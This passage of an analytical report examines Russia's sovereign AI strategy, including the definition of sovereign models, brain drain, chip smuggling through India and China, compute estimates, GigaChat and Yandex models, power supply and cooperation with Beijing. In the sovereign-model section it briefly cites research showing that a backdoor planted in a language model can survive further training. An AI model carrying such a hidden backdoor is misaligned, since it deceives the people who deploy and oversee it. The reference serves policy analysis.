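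Adoption in this version is also a way to pay for independence. RIA Novosti reported that Putin asked the government for measures, including new laws, that would speed up the use of sovereign models everywhere and so create an "economic basis" for investing in them. Foundation models are expensive to train and Russian developers have few customers abroad, so domestic sales have to cover the cost. If ministries, factories and hospitals adopt Russian models, their payments fund the next model and developers learn from their complaints what to fix. Putin told companies and officials to give domestic developers constant feedback.

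According to headlines in Ведомости, he also proposed a public-private partnership scheme to build data centres quickly and a smartphone window in which users choose an AI app. After a 2017 settlement between Google and the Russian competition authority, Android phones in Russia offered a similar choice of search engine. Yandex's share of searches on those phones rose considerably, but Yandex already had a good search engine. A choice window can bring a Russian model its first users, but whether they stay will depend on how it compares with easily available Chinese models.

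If Russian models are clearly worse than foreign ones, every organisation compelled to adopt them loses productivity, which adoption was meant to raise. Putin's two aims are compatible only while the quality gap stays small or the work is simple. Much office work is simple, so the plan could succeed in ministries and still fail in software engineering or drug research, where the best models now do far more than ordinary ones.

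### What counts as a sovereign model

Putin is relying on sovereign foundation models, but Russians disagree about what counts as one. On the strictest view, Russians must have trained the model from scratch in Russia. On a looser view, it can be a foreign open-weight model that Russians have trained further on their own data. Some would accept an unmodified foreign model if it runs on servers in Russia.

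In November 2025, Putin said that Russian specialists must train and fully supervise the country's models at all stages, including the testing of the final product, according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin*. Taken literally, this requirement excludes adapted foreign models, because their pretraining took place abroad. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from enormous amounts of text.

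The www1.ru account of the April 2026 meeting goes further, describing AI development without foreign algorithm libraries. Nearly every laboratory, including those in Russia and China, builds its models with PyTorch, a free software library that originated at Facebook. Russia could build a replacement, but it would take years and would not improve quality. The site may have made Putin's position sound stricter than he meant.

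By November 2026 he was describing the requirement as Russian control of a model's safety, quality and behaviour, according to the business news agency Prime. Taken alone, this is his loosest formulation, since an adapted Chinese model could meet it if a Russian institute tested and corrected the model's behaviour. None of his formulations specifies how much foreign code or data a sovereign model may contain.

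The right test depends on the danger. Hosting a model in Russia is enough to guard against Putin's "button", but it does very little against hidden foreign influence. Further training helps with the visible part of that influence, such as how a model describes the war in Ukraine, but Anthropic's backdoor experiment suggests that a deliberately planted backdoor can survive it. A model that Russians trained from scratch is the safest against foreign influence, though it will still have learnt from a largely English-language internet unless its developers filter the data heavily, and it will probably have run on foreign chips.

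Training from scratch also maintains a group of people who know how to do it, an advantage that Putin's arguments mostly leave out. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, a country that had only ever adapted them would have to start from nothing. This is a better argument for at least one expensive Russian model than any argument about values, and it holds even if some hospitals use other models.

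The definition also affects which companies get the money. Sber says it trains GigaChat itself, and it would benefit from a strict definition because few Russian companies could afford to do the same. Yandex and T-Bank, a large digital bank, have used the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, so a strict definition could exclude some of their products from state contracts. In 2024, Vladimir Betelin of the Russian Academy of Sciences took a middle position, arguing that Russia should build its own AI where that makes economic sense.

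Existing rules set a precedent for the looser view. The state register of Russian software, which gives products an advantage in public purchasing, mainly examines ownership. A Russian person or company must hold the rights, and payments to foreigners must stay below a set share of the product's revenue. These criteria work tolerably for an accounting program but miss what matters for a language model, because a company can own all of its application's code while the model inside was trained in Hangzhou. Putin's request in November for further measures, "including at the legislative level", concerned adoption and investment, but any law that favours sovereign models will have to define them, and the test adopted in the purchasing rules will matter more than his speeches.

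### Results so far

The clearest published results are about research. In *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*, the science ministry (Минобрнауки) reported 165 AI articles in top-quartile journals for 2024, against a planned 90, and a Russian H-index in AI of 78, against a planned 56. An H-index of 78 means that 78 papers have at least 78 citations each.

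These are real papers, and publishing in good journals became harder for Russian scientists after 2022, but the results are weak evidence that the strategy worked. Researchers beat the plan by 83%, so its target was probably too low. An H-index can hardly fall, because old papers keep their citations, so a rising one may reflect work from before the strategy existed. In 2025, a year after beating its publication targets, Russia was missing from Stanford HAI's chart of notable AI models.

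This is the best example of the complaint that the targets reward form over results. The complaint also applies to public trust, readiness indexes and a ranking of regions by speed of adoption, in which a governor can move up by buying many chatbots that nobody uses. Planners understandably like such measures, because papers and graduates are easier to count than it is to judge whether a Russian model is good enough to replace a foreign one. The answer to that question may also be embarrassing.

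### The people who left

In its 2019 strategy, Russia promised to end the shortage of specialists by 2030, partly by attracting leading Russian scientists back from abroad. After February 2022, many specialists left instead. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left the country and not returned. He said about 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. Johannes Wachs studied the locations that programmers list on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that by November 2022 about 11% of active Russian developers had listed a new country, against under 3% in comparable countries nearby. Those who left were more active and better connected than those who stayed.

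These figures cover programmers in general, and nobody has a good count of AI researchers alone. AI researchers probably left at a higher rate, since English-speaking specialists with published work find it easiest to get jobs abroad. Some of the people who left have built large businesses. The Yandex founder Arkady Volozh set up Nebius, an AI computing company in the Netherlands, with many former Yandex engineers. In 2025 Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with computing power under a contract that the press valued at $17.4 billion over about five years. By comparison, all Russian organisations together are supposed to spend $9.3 billion on AI in 2030.

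Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, uses Nebius to argue that the problem is the country, not its engineers. He writes that no Russia-based company could have won the contract Nebius won, because of sanctions and because no global corporation would give Russian state agencies access to its data.

Russia has kept most of its programmers but lost many of its best, and the official answer is to train replacements. An output of 15,500 graduates a year would be large, but a new graduate does not replace someone who has trained large models for ten years, and experienced people are also the ones who teach. Salaries abroad will tempt the best graduates too. Putin's other answer is AI adoption, which suits Russia because it requires many ordinary engineers and few outstanding ones.

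### State money and state customers

Kiselev's wider argument is that countries where a small circle holds all the power are bound to stagnate technologically. He recalls that in 2016 the MIT historian Loren Graham told a Sber panel in St Petersburg that Russia wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning the products of innovation without the property rights, independent courts and political competition behind them. Kiselev thinks little has changed. Spending on research as a share of GDP has barely moved since 2010, shares in the social-media company VK have lost more than 80% of their value in five years despite state support, and GigaChat is a niche product, mainly for the state sector.

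China is a problem for this conclusion, because its AI companies are close behind the American ones even though its courts are not independent and it allows no political competition. Unlike Russia, China has a huge market in which many private firms compete, and it has far more capital. Kiselev's evidence supports that narrower explanation at least as well as his own. GigaChat, described as a niche product for Russian ministries, is a failure by the standard of 2019, when Russian AI was to win a significant share of the world market. But it comes close to meeting officials' main aim in 2026, which is to have systems that no foreigner can switch off.

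The dominance of state companies is harder to defend. Sber helped draft the strategy, co-founded the association that coordinates business under it, builds the leading sovereign model and hosts the conference at which Putin announces each change. Sber can therefore shape the rules its competitors must follow, even though Putin, like the 2019 text, calls for competition among developers in principle. Gateway House's *The Kremlin* (2026), an Indian study of 38 Russian AI companies and their links to the state, describes the Kremlin as the architect of the whole system and state-backed funding as its support.

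That funding is small. Mishustin promised 5.2 billion roubles of federal money for AI development in 2024, less than $60 million. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* (2024) said shortages of investment, equipment and personnel could stop the strategy. Officials would like business to contribute more. *Identification of National Research Priorities in AI*, a slide deck by Sokolov, Yatskin and Maibakh (2025), sets out goals for the national research programme under which 5% of business research spending would go on AI and another 15% on research that uses AI. Business research spending has not grown, however, so these shares would still not amount to much money.

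Officials respond to all this mainly by pointing to resilience. Mishustin said that Russian manufacturers had adapted to the attempts to cut them off. In Digital Watch's *Russia aims for AI leadership by 2030*, Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, said that Russia trailed the United States and China but could improve its standing by 2030 with its own talent and models, despite sanctions on computing resources. He was bolder at a Shanghai AI conference in 2026, saying "We are not playing catch-up," according to a-ai.ru, the AI Alliance's site. The site also reported that the new GigaChat 3.5 Ultra was 40% more compact than its predecessor and generated long texts four times faster. Those gains are useful for a country short of chips, but supporting Vedyakhin's claim would require comparing GigaChat with other countries' models, not just with an older version of itself.

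The Kremlin has more or less conceded that officials put form over results. At the April meeting it told the heads of government departments to stop sending formal replies and to demonstrate working systems once a year, www1.ru reported. This is an improvement, because it is harder to hide a system's failure in a demonstration than in a report, but demonstrations can still mislead. In December 2018 Russian state television praised a dancing robot at a youth technology forum in Yaroslavl that was actually a man in a costume. Outside judges would be a better safeguard, but the plan has none. The headquarters under Grigorenko and Oreshkin sets the tasks, pushes the ministries to complete them, and decides whether they have succeeded.

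## Chips, data centres and sanctions

Russia makes no chips suitable for training large AI models, and the countries that do have refused to sell them to Russia since February 2022. Russian companies have continued to buy them through third countries, and Sber has continued to release larger models. Whether the sanctions hold Russian AI back or only make it more expensive depends on how many chips get through and what Russia can do with them.

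### What the controls cut off

On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for almost any controlled electronics, computers or telecommunications equipment going to Russia, and announced that it would refuse most applications. The EU followed a day later by amending a decision dating from Russia's first attack on Ukraine in 2014. The consolidated text, *Council Decision 2014/512/CFSP* (2026), was in its 52nd version by 24 July 2026, largely because governments keep adding goods and companies as Russia finds new sources.

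Direct sales stopped within days. Nvidia suspended shipments to Russia in early March 2022 and unveiled the H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom, later that month, so no Russian company has been able to order one legally from Nvidia. In October Nvidia closed its Russian operations, including a Moscow laboratory listed as one of its four largest in Leave Russia, a database of corporate exits. Vanian (2022), in *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions*, doubted that even China could help, but Chinese traders later became Russia's main suppliers.

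The controls also covered goods made entirely outside the United States. Under its foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over items that foreign factories make with American software or machinery. Every advanced chip factory depends on both, so TSMC stopped working for Russian customers, and Taiwan's government soon added restrictions of its own. Two Russian designers lost their manufacturer as a result. TSMC had made MCST's Elbrus processors and Baikal Electronics' Baikal line with processes as fine as 16 nanometres. (Roughly speaking, fewer nanometres mean smaller and more efficient transistors.)

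This hurt Russian AI less than it might seem, because Elbrus and Baikal are general-purpose processors, which run operating systems and databases. Training a neural network takes accelerators that do thousands of multiplications at once. Sber had tested Elbrus servers in late 2021, while supply was still normal, and found them too weak for its systems. After 2022, Baikal tried to move at least packaging, the last stage of production, to Russia. According to 2024 press reports, about half of the processors packaged there were defective.

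The ban on chipmaking equipment will probably do the most lasting damage. Russia's largest chipmaker, Mikron, in Zelenograd near Moscow, makes chips for bank cards and transport tickets, mostly at 180 to 90 nanometres. Intel's 90-nanometre Pentium 4 from 2004 had about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre, while the H100 has about 98 million. An accelerator from Mikron's 90-nanometre line would therefore have roughly a hundredth of the H100's transistors in the same area, and each transistor would use far more power.

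In 2025 a Zelenograd firm and a Belarusian partner completed Russia's first home-made lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon at 350 nanometres. The state plans to reach 28 nanometres by 2030. If it succeeds, which would be remarkable, Russian factories will be using technology like that of Nvidia's suppliers between about 2012 and 2015.

Russian companies' remaining option was to rent chips abroad. Amazon and Google stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers in March 2022, and in 2024 Microsoft cut many Russian companies off from its cloud products after the EU banned the supply of business software. But for years American export rules covered shipping a chip much more clearly than selling time on it, so a Russian company could still rent one through a front firm in a third country.

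### The servers from India

Most of what outsiders know about Russia's chip supply comes from customs records. In October 2024, Bloomberg News used them to show that Shreya Life Sciences, a drugmaker in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. According to the extract of Bloomberg's report published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, specifications were available for 998 of the servers, all of which had H100 chips.

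Shreya, a drugmaker, was an unusual exporter of AI servers, but it had connections in Russia. The Decoder noted that it relied heavily on Russian business and had borrowed $86 million between 2011 and 2013 from Promsvyazbank, a Moscow bank that later came under sanctions. The buyers were two Russian trading companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S LLC. Trade records list the importer but not the final user, so nobody outside Russia can say for certain where the servers are now. TechSpot pointed out that the exports were legal in India because the country has not joined the Western sanctions.

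Each XE9680 holds eight accelerators, so the 998 documented servers contained 7,984 H100s. The whole consignment contained 8,888 accelerators, a few of which may have been AMD's rival chip. Dividing $300 million by 1,111 gives $270,000 a server, close to the average of $260,000 that TechSpot reported, or about $33,000 per accelerator, including its share of the rest of the server. American buyers were paying roughly the same for such servers in 2024. On the declared prices, Russia paid almost no premium for evading the sanctions. The trading companies presumably added a margin when they sold the servers on, and declared customs values are sometimes false, but Russia does not appear to have paid several times the normal price.

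The United States was already targeting such suppliers. In August 2024 the U.S. Treasury's *As Russia Feels Effects of Multilateral Sanctions Campaign, Treasury Takes Further Action* announced measures by two departments against nearly 400 people and companies, many of them in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. On 30 October, three days after the Bloomberg report and months after the servers had reached Russia, the Treasury put Shreya on its sanctions list. India's foreign ministry replied that the Indian companies on the list had not broken Indian law.

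Sanctioning individual suppliers does little to keep Nvidia chips out of Russia, because a new supplier can be set up in a week. In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported, from customs data, that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the invasion. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*, over 300 companies from the Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and elsewhere took part. Most made a single delivery, so they lose nothing if Washington blacklists them afterwards. Finland has, however, charged the head of a Vantaa firm that supplied Nvidia chips to a sanctioned company in St Petersburg.

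Yle's total is smaller than the $300 million from Shreya alone, most likely because a Dell server goes through customs as a Dell product, even when Nvidia chips make up most of its value. Both sums are only lower bounds on the size of the trade.

By 2026 the offers were for newer chips. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes Runli Tech, a reseller in the Chinese city of Foshan that advertises on a Russian-language Telegram channel. On 12 October it offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, then in Malaysia, for shipment to Russia through Hong Kong. At eight chips per server, that is 640 B300s, with about the computing power of 1,500 H100s. Another post promised delivery of H200 servers with customs clearance and a full set of documents. These are advertisements, and WireScreen has a commercial interest in finding violations because it sells data for sanctions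 compliance. But trade data showed that Runli Tech had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russia in the past three years.

On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Three days later Runli Tech warned its Russian readers that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong "no longer guarantees the possibility of legal re-export". According to an investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus, cited by RBC-Ukraine, a scandal at Nvidia disrupted supplies to Russia through China. Chinese intermediaries ran out of stock and turned to an independent American seller, who refused to supply them for fear of prosecution. Enforcement seems to work better on the few companies that make or first sell the chips than on the hundreds that resell them.

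Russia is also a small buyer in this trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip that does the same AI work as one H100.) The whole Indian consignment equals just over 1% of that median. Chinese laboratories had far more money than Russian ones, and much more reason to think they could catch up.

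### How much compute Russia has

Yandex and Sber published the sizes of their main clusters before the war. Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, contain 3,776 Nvidia A100s in total, and Sber's Christofari Neo has more than 700. The A100 does AI calculations about a third as fast as its successor, the H100, so together these machines equal about 1,400 H100s. One American cluster from the same period, Meta's Research SuperCluster, had 16,000 A100s, according to the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026).

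Adding the accelerators from India brings the total to just over 10,000 H100-equivalents, a reasonable minimum if the servers stayed in Russia. www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025) also reported about 10,000 graphics processors in Russian data centres, and quoted a vice-president of the state telecoms company Rostelecom as saying the country would need 70,000 by 2030. The two figures match partly by coincidence, because the first is in H100-equivalents and the second counts processors. The pre-war clusters and the Indian servers alone contain over 13,000 chips, so the industry's count must have left some out. Companies that buy smuggled servers have good reason not to report them.

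Sber's budget suggests an upper limit on the number of AI chips it could buy. Its chief executive, German Gref, said that the bank had spent 150 billion roubles on AI in 2025 and would spend 350 billion in 2026, nearly all of it on generative AI, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). At about 80 roubles to the dollar, the two years add up to $6.3 billion. If half went on hardware, and each H100-equivalent cost $45,000 to allow for buildings and middlemen, Sber would have bought about 70,000. This is a guess, and probably too high, since Sber itself still complains of a shortage. The April 2026 digest from Sber's Indian branch lists a lack of computing power among the main constraints on the Russian market.

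Russia would then have between 10,000 and 70,000 H100-equivalents, more likely in the lower half of that range. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total above 15 million in January 2026, so Russia's share would be between 0.07% and 0.5%, compared with its share of about 2% of world economic output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

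Published datasets cannot narrow the range much. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, while traditional supercomputing countries such as Germany, Japan and France had been reduced to marginal roles. But Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) explain in *GPU Clusters* that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the global total and depends on uneven reporting, so it is bound to miss most of what Russians buy quietly.

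### What an exaflop means

The 2024 strategy's target of one exaflop by 2030 could require a few hundred H100 chips or tens of thousands, depending on how precise each calculation is. Weather models and nuclear simulations usually store each number in 64 bits, while AI models work well with 16 or 8. An H100 is nearly 60 times faster at 8 bits than at 64.

| Precision | Speed of one H100 | H100s per exaflop | Approximate power |
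|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 34 teraflops | 29,400 | 41 MW |
| 32-bit | 67 teraflops | 14,900 | 21 MW |
| 16-bit | 989 teraflops | 1,010 | 1.4 MW |
| 8-bit | 1,979 teraflops | 505 | 0.7 MW |

The speeds are Nvidia's peak figures, and the last column is based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and network. Nvidia also quotes twice the 8-bit speed for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, and at that speed 253 H100s would be enough.

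The strategy's target is almost certainly an exaflop at 64 bits. Its baseline for Russian capacity in 2022 is 0.073 exaflops, and the seven Russian machines in the Top500, the half-yearly ranking of supercomputers, at the end of that year had a combined score of 0.0737 on its 64-bit test. Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer scored 0.561 exaflops on the same test with 14,400 H100s, and at that rate one exaflop takes about 25,700. Russia may already be more than a third of the way to the target, if the servers from India count.

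Russia will be tempted to meet its national computing target by changing the unit of measurement. *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem*, a press article from June 2026, describes a new AI faculty at Moscow State University that was to open with 72 students and access to MSU-270, one of the country's most powerful supercomputers. The university unveiled the machine in 2023 and advertised it as having about a hundred accelerators and 400 petaflops (0.4 exaflops) of computing power. A hundred H100s reach that figure only at 8-bit precision, and only if the count includes operations the chips skip because they involve zeros. Counted this way, two and a half such machines, with about 250 chips in total, would meet the national target on paper.

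Even the honest version of Russia's 2030 target, 25,700 H100s, is small by frontier standards. The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which Epoch AI estimates has 946 megawatts of computing power. The 25,700 H100s would draw about 36 megawatts, less than 4% as much. OpenAI got about 1.7 million H100-equivalents out of 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. At the same ratio, Colossus 2 has around 850,000, and Russia's whole target is about 3% of that.

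### GigaChat and Yandex's models

Sber has done more with its chips than this comparison suggests. In November 2025 it released the parameters of two GigaChat models, Ultra Preview and Lightning, both trained from scratch. Business Report's *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025), which reads much like a press release, called them breakthroughs. Ultra Preview has 702 billion parameters but uses only about 36 billion of them for each word, a design known as mixture-of-experts. It is very close in size and design to DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each word.

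DeepSeek reported that training its model took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. The training took less than two months of computing time and used fewer than a quarter as many accelerators as Russia received from India. Sanctions have not stopped Russia from training models of this size, and a company with a few thousand smuggled chips can do it.

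The frontier had moved well beyond this by then. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 150 times as much computation to train as DeepSeek V3. A training run of that size would take nearly five years on 10,000 H100s running continuously. Even on 70,000 it would take eight months, during which those chips could do nothing else.

The quality of the Russian models is harder to establish. In November 2025 Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin said that GigaChat 2 MAX was comparable to ChatGPT 4.0 and Ultra Preview to ChatGPT 5.0, according to The Kathmandu Post (2025). He also said that the United States and China were six to nine months ahead of Russia and that the gap in computing was likely to grow. These claims do not fit together well, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 only three months earlier, so if Ultra Preview matched it, Russia was closer than he said.

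Independent results for the 2026 models are scarce. The best-known Russian-language benchmark, MERA, comes from the AI Alliance, which Sber co-founded, so its results are not enough to establish how Sber's models compare with foreign ones. One preview was similar in size and design to a Chinese model from the year before and apparently needed similar computation, so it most likely performed at about the same level. That would put it roughly a year behind the frontier when it came out. An industry figure quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* said that Russians had started later and had less computing power and training data than Western companies.

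Sber followed with GigaChat Ultra in March 2026 and GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in the summer. According to a-ai.ru, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has a hybrid architecture with linear attention. An ordinary language model compares each new word with all the words before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so the work grows only in proportion to the length, at some risk of losing details. A hybrid uses both methods. This makes sense for a developer that has to serve many users with few chips. So does model compression, which Vedyakhin described as Sber's next step in a 2026 report carried by Euronext.

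Yandex instead saved most of the compute for pretraining its larger model, YandexGPT 5 Pro, by starting from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. It trained its small open model, the 8-billion-parameter YandexGPT 5 Lite, from scratch. Yandex has strong engineers and the largest disclosed clusters of any Russian company, so its reliance on Qwen probably means that compute is too scarce to use on repeating pretraining that Alibaba has already done.

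### Cheap power and small reactors

Putin has responded to the shortage of chips by emphasising Russia's electricity supply. At Sber's conference in November 2025, he called it a strategic asset and a competitive advantage, and said that data centres could use coal power in the Kuzbass, large hydroelectric stations and existing nuclear plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International. He also promised mass production of small nuclear plants, floating and on land, and 38 new reactor units in less than two decades, mainly in the Urals, Siberia and the Far East. The 38 units would have almost as much capacity as all of Russia's current nuclear plants.

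Those plants can produce about 28 gigawatts, enough for nearly thirty data centres the size of Colossus 2. Even on the generous estimate of 70,000 H100-equivalents, Russia's chips would need only about 120 megawatts with cooling, less than a thousandth of the country's average electricity consumption. Rosatom's data centre beside the Kalinin nuclear plant was designed for 48 megawatts, which could in principle power all the H100s in the 2030 target. For the country as a whole, the bottleneck is therefore chips, and electricity would become one only if Russia acquired ten or twenty times as many chips.

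Some areas are short of electricity, however. ComNews, a Russian telecoms news site, reported in July 2026 that companies could no longer build new data centres in key locations and were looking to the regions. Nezavisimaya Gazeta argued in June that a cold climate and low tariffs were not enough for AI. Even southern Irkutsk, which has some of the cheapest hydroelectric power in the world, ran short after cryptocurrency miners moved in, and in 2025 the government banned mining there until 2031. A large AI data centre would put a similar load on the grid.

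In his speech of 26 November 2026, Putin called electricity the bottleneck and proposed modernising grids and building more large and small nuclear plants, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*. A day later Kirill Dmitriev, head of the state investment fund RDIF, told RBC that data centre demand had pushed waiting times for gas turbines to four or five years worldwide. Russia has a particular problem because Siemens and General Electric, which supplied many of its large turbines, have left, and Russian factories make few of their own.

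Small nuclear reactors will not help Russia power AI data centres soon. Putin said Russia is "probably the only country in the world" that already produces and uses them (Interfax, *Nuclear energy potential to enable expanding AI capacities in Russia*, 2025). Russia leads in this field, though China has run a plant with two small reactors commercially since the end of 2023. But Russia's floating plant, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, produces only 70 megawatts and took about twelve years to build. The first Russian plant on land, in Yakutia, is due to produce 55 megawatts from 2028. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, so a developer who orders a reactor today cannot know which chips it will power.

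Putin wants small plants near users because, he says, answers have to arrive in fractions of a second, but this argument is also weaker than it sounds. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, while a chatbot takes seconds to write its answer. Training does not involve users, so it can be done far from them. Proximity matters for machines that react in real time, but those mostly need a small model on site.

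Cheap electricity doesn't save much money either. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses nearly 15,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $1,200 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If Russian power were half that price, the saving over five years would be around $2,900, or 9% of what the chip cost on the Indian route. A middleman's 10% markup would cancel that saving. Interest is a larger expense than electricity. Sber's April digest put the central bank's key rate at 15% and inflation at 6%, so a Russian company that borrowed $33,000 at the key rate to buy one chip would pay about $3,000 in interest above inflation in the first year, compared with $1,200 for electricity.

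The war also puts Russian data centres at risk. Kiselev writes in his Carnegie article that Russian energy companies spend their own money on air defence. A data centre next to a power plant is exposed to the same Ukrainian drones, which is another argument for building in Siberia, if the grid there can take the load.

### Do the sanctions bind?

There is a reasonable case that sanctions only raise costs. Russians paid close to the normal price for 8,888 accelerators in five months of 2024, and Selectel, a Russian cloud company, rents out H100 and H200 chips despite the embargo. Sber trained a model with 702 billion parameters. But Russia has at most half a percent of the world's compute, so Firstpost's *Russia’s uncomfortable advantage in the age of sanctions*, an opinion article on the 2025 conference, overstates a good deal when it suggests that Western pressure has helped to create another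 centre of gravity in AI. Sanctions have still helped some Russian companies at home. BTW Media argued that they raise Yandex Cloud's costs but also remove Amazon, Microsoft and Google from its market.

Most Russian customers do not need a frontier cluster. CNews Analytics, the research arm of a Russian technology site, interviewed large customers and manufacturers between July and September 2026 and found that most of them wanted balanced, mid-sized systems for running models, searching their own documents and operating agents. Grey imports can supply these systems, which matter much more to Putin's adoption targets than the largest training runs do.

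Russia was also behind before the sanctions. Its best clusters were small in 2021, when anyone could buy Nvidia's chips, and Kiselev's argument that weak courts and property rights stifle innovation would apply without sanctions too. The fairest comparison may be with rich countries under no embargo, such as France or Germany, which have also fallen far behind the United States. Miller's *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent* calls Russia a bit player even though it has smuggled in thousands of chips, some of them for drones. Without the controls, Russia would probably end up with a few respectable laboratories but no frontier one.

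The evidence that sanctions do limit Russia's access to chips is about scale. Sber planned to spend about $4.4 billion on AI in 2026. At the Indian price, a third of that would buy over 40,000 accelerators in one year, several times the largest documented consignment. But during Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Gref said on television that Sber wanted Chinese processors. www1.ru's *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"* (2026) reported that the most likely candidate was a Huawei chip for which ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were already competing. Sber would be unlikely to compete for that chip if it could buy all the Nvidia chips it could afford, especially since, as Vedyakhin has said, any alternative chip struggles against CUDA, the Nvidia software on which developers build their models.

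Smuggled hardware is also less useful than the same hardware bought openly. A large training run needs thousands of chips of one type, fast networking equipment to link them, which is itself under export controls, and replacements for the parts that fail every week. A buyer who collects servers from hundreds of one-time sellers, without a warranty, can rent them out a few at a time much more easily than combine them into one machine. The 2024 consignment was exceptional because a single exporter shipped over a thousand identical servers, and such an exporter is the easiest kind for the Treasury to find.

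Sanctions mainly raise Russia's costs for AI office assistants and for training models a year or so behind the leaders, but they seriously restrict work near the frontier. Lifting them would still leave Russia with most of its other handicaps. Because Russia has already lost legal access to chips, factories and most foreign cloud services, a Western AI bloc has little more of this kind to threaten, and the prospect of tighter controls gives Moscow no strong reason to compromise. The bloc could still put pressure on the intermediaries that sell Russia chips. WireScreen cites an estimate that China provides 88% of Russia's advanced chips by value.

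## Working with China as the weaker partner

Chinese traders already sell Russia most of its advanced chips, many of them designed in America. The Chinese state could do far more, because China has its own accelerators, most of the best open-weight models and the only AI industry close to the American one. Moscow has openly sought the Chinese state's help since the end of 2024. So far it has mostly obtained declarations, and the Chinese AI that Russians actually use is largely software that anyone can download.

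### What the two governments have agreed

On 30 December 2024 Putin ordered the government and Sber to work with China on AI research and development, and possibly to publish an international journal of the results, Konstantinovsky (2025) reported for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Kremlin published the order on its website on New Year's Day. Dawn's *Putin orders developing of AI cooperation with Beijing* (2025) quotes the instruction to "ensure further co-operation" with China, which is a vague goal. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times named the prime minister, Mishustin, and Sber's Gref as the people responsible, with a progress report due by April 2025. There is no public trace of the report, if they wrote one.

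In February 2025 Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin told Reuters that the bank's scientists planned joint research with Chinese researchers. He did not name a Chinese partner, and Reuters added that little was publicly known about the depth of the two countries' AI cooperation. A month earlier, the president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute had promised more work with Sber.

Putin and Xi have also mentioned AI at each of their yearly summits. In their joint statement of May 2024 they agreed to hold regular consultations on AI and open-source technology, and each welcomed the other's proposals for governing AI. In May 2025 Xi listed AI last among promising areas, after trade, energy, agriculture and aerospace, according to a summary by Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The joint statement of May 2026 went furthest, opposing the use of AI by individual states, meaning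 the United States, as a geopolitical tool for staying dominant, and repeating the two leaders' intention to cooperate on military uses of AI (TASS's *Russia, China oppose use of AI by individual countries to maintain dominance*).

The practical commitments in the 2026 joint statement are weak. According to the machine translation in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*, the two governments agree to "explore" a mechanism for cooperation on software, and to expand work on AI while taking into account their own laws and "national development priorities". That last condition lets China put its own companies first.

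The list of 40 cooperation documents that accompanied the summit, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed in full, is a better guide to what it produced. Twelve are deals by Chinese state news organisations. Others cover nuclear fusion, a cross-border railway track, film-making and quarantine rules for Russian animal feed. None has AI in its title, although some of the university agreements may well include it. The newsletter Digital Watch compared the summit with Trump's visit to Beijing a few days earlier and found Russia and China more comfortable talking about sensitive subjects such as military AI than the US and China were. That is true, but partly because it is easier to talk about AI with a country that is not a competitor.

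More institutions followed in the second half of the year. In July Russia became one of the 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China proposed and will host in Shanghai (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Digital minister Shadaev signed for Russia, and Oreshkin, who co-heads Putin's AI headquarters, led the delegation, according to Sputnik's *Russia and China Move to Shape a Fairer Global AI Order* (2026). In September a Russian–Chinese expert council on AI met for the first time, in Irkutsk. The local news agency SIA (2026) described it as the key working body for synchronising the two countries' "technology stacks". In October the two prime ministers named AI, biotechnology and the digital economy as new drivers of growth, according to China Daily's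 *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026).

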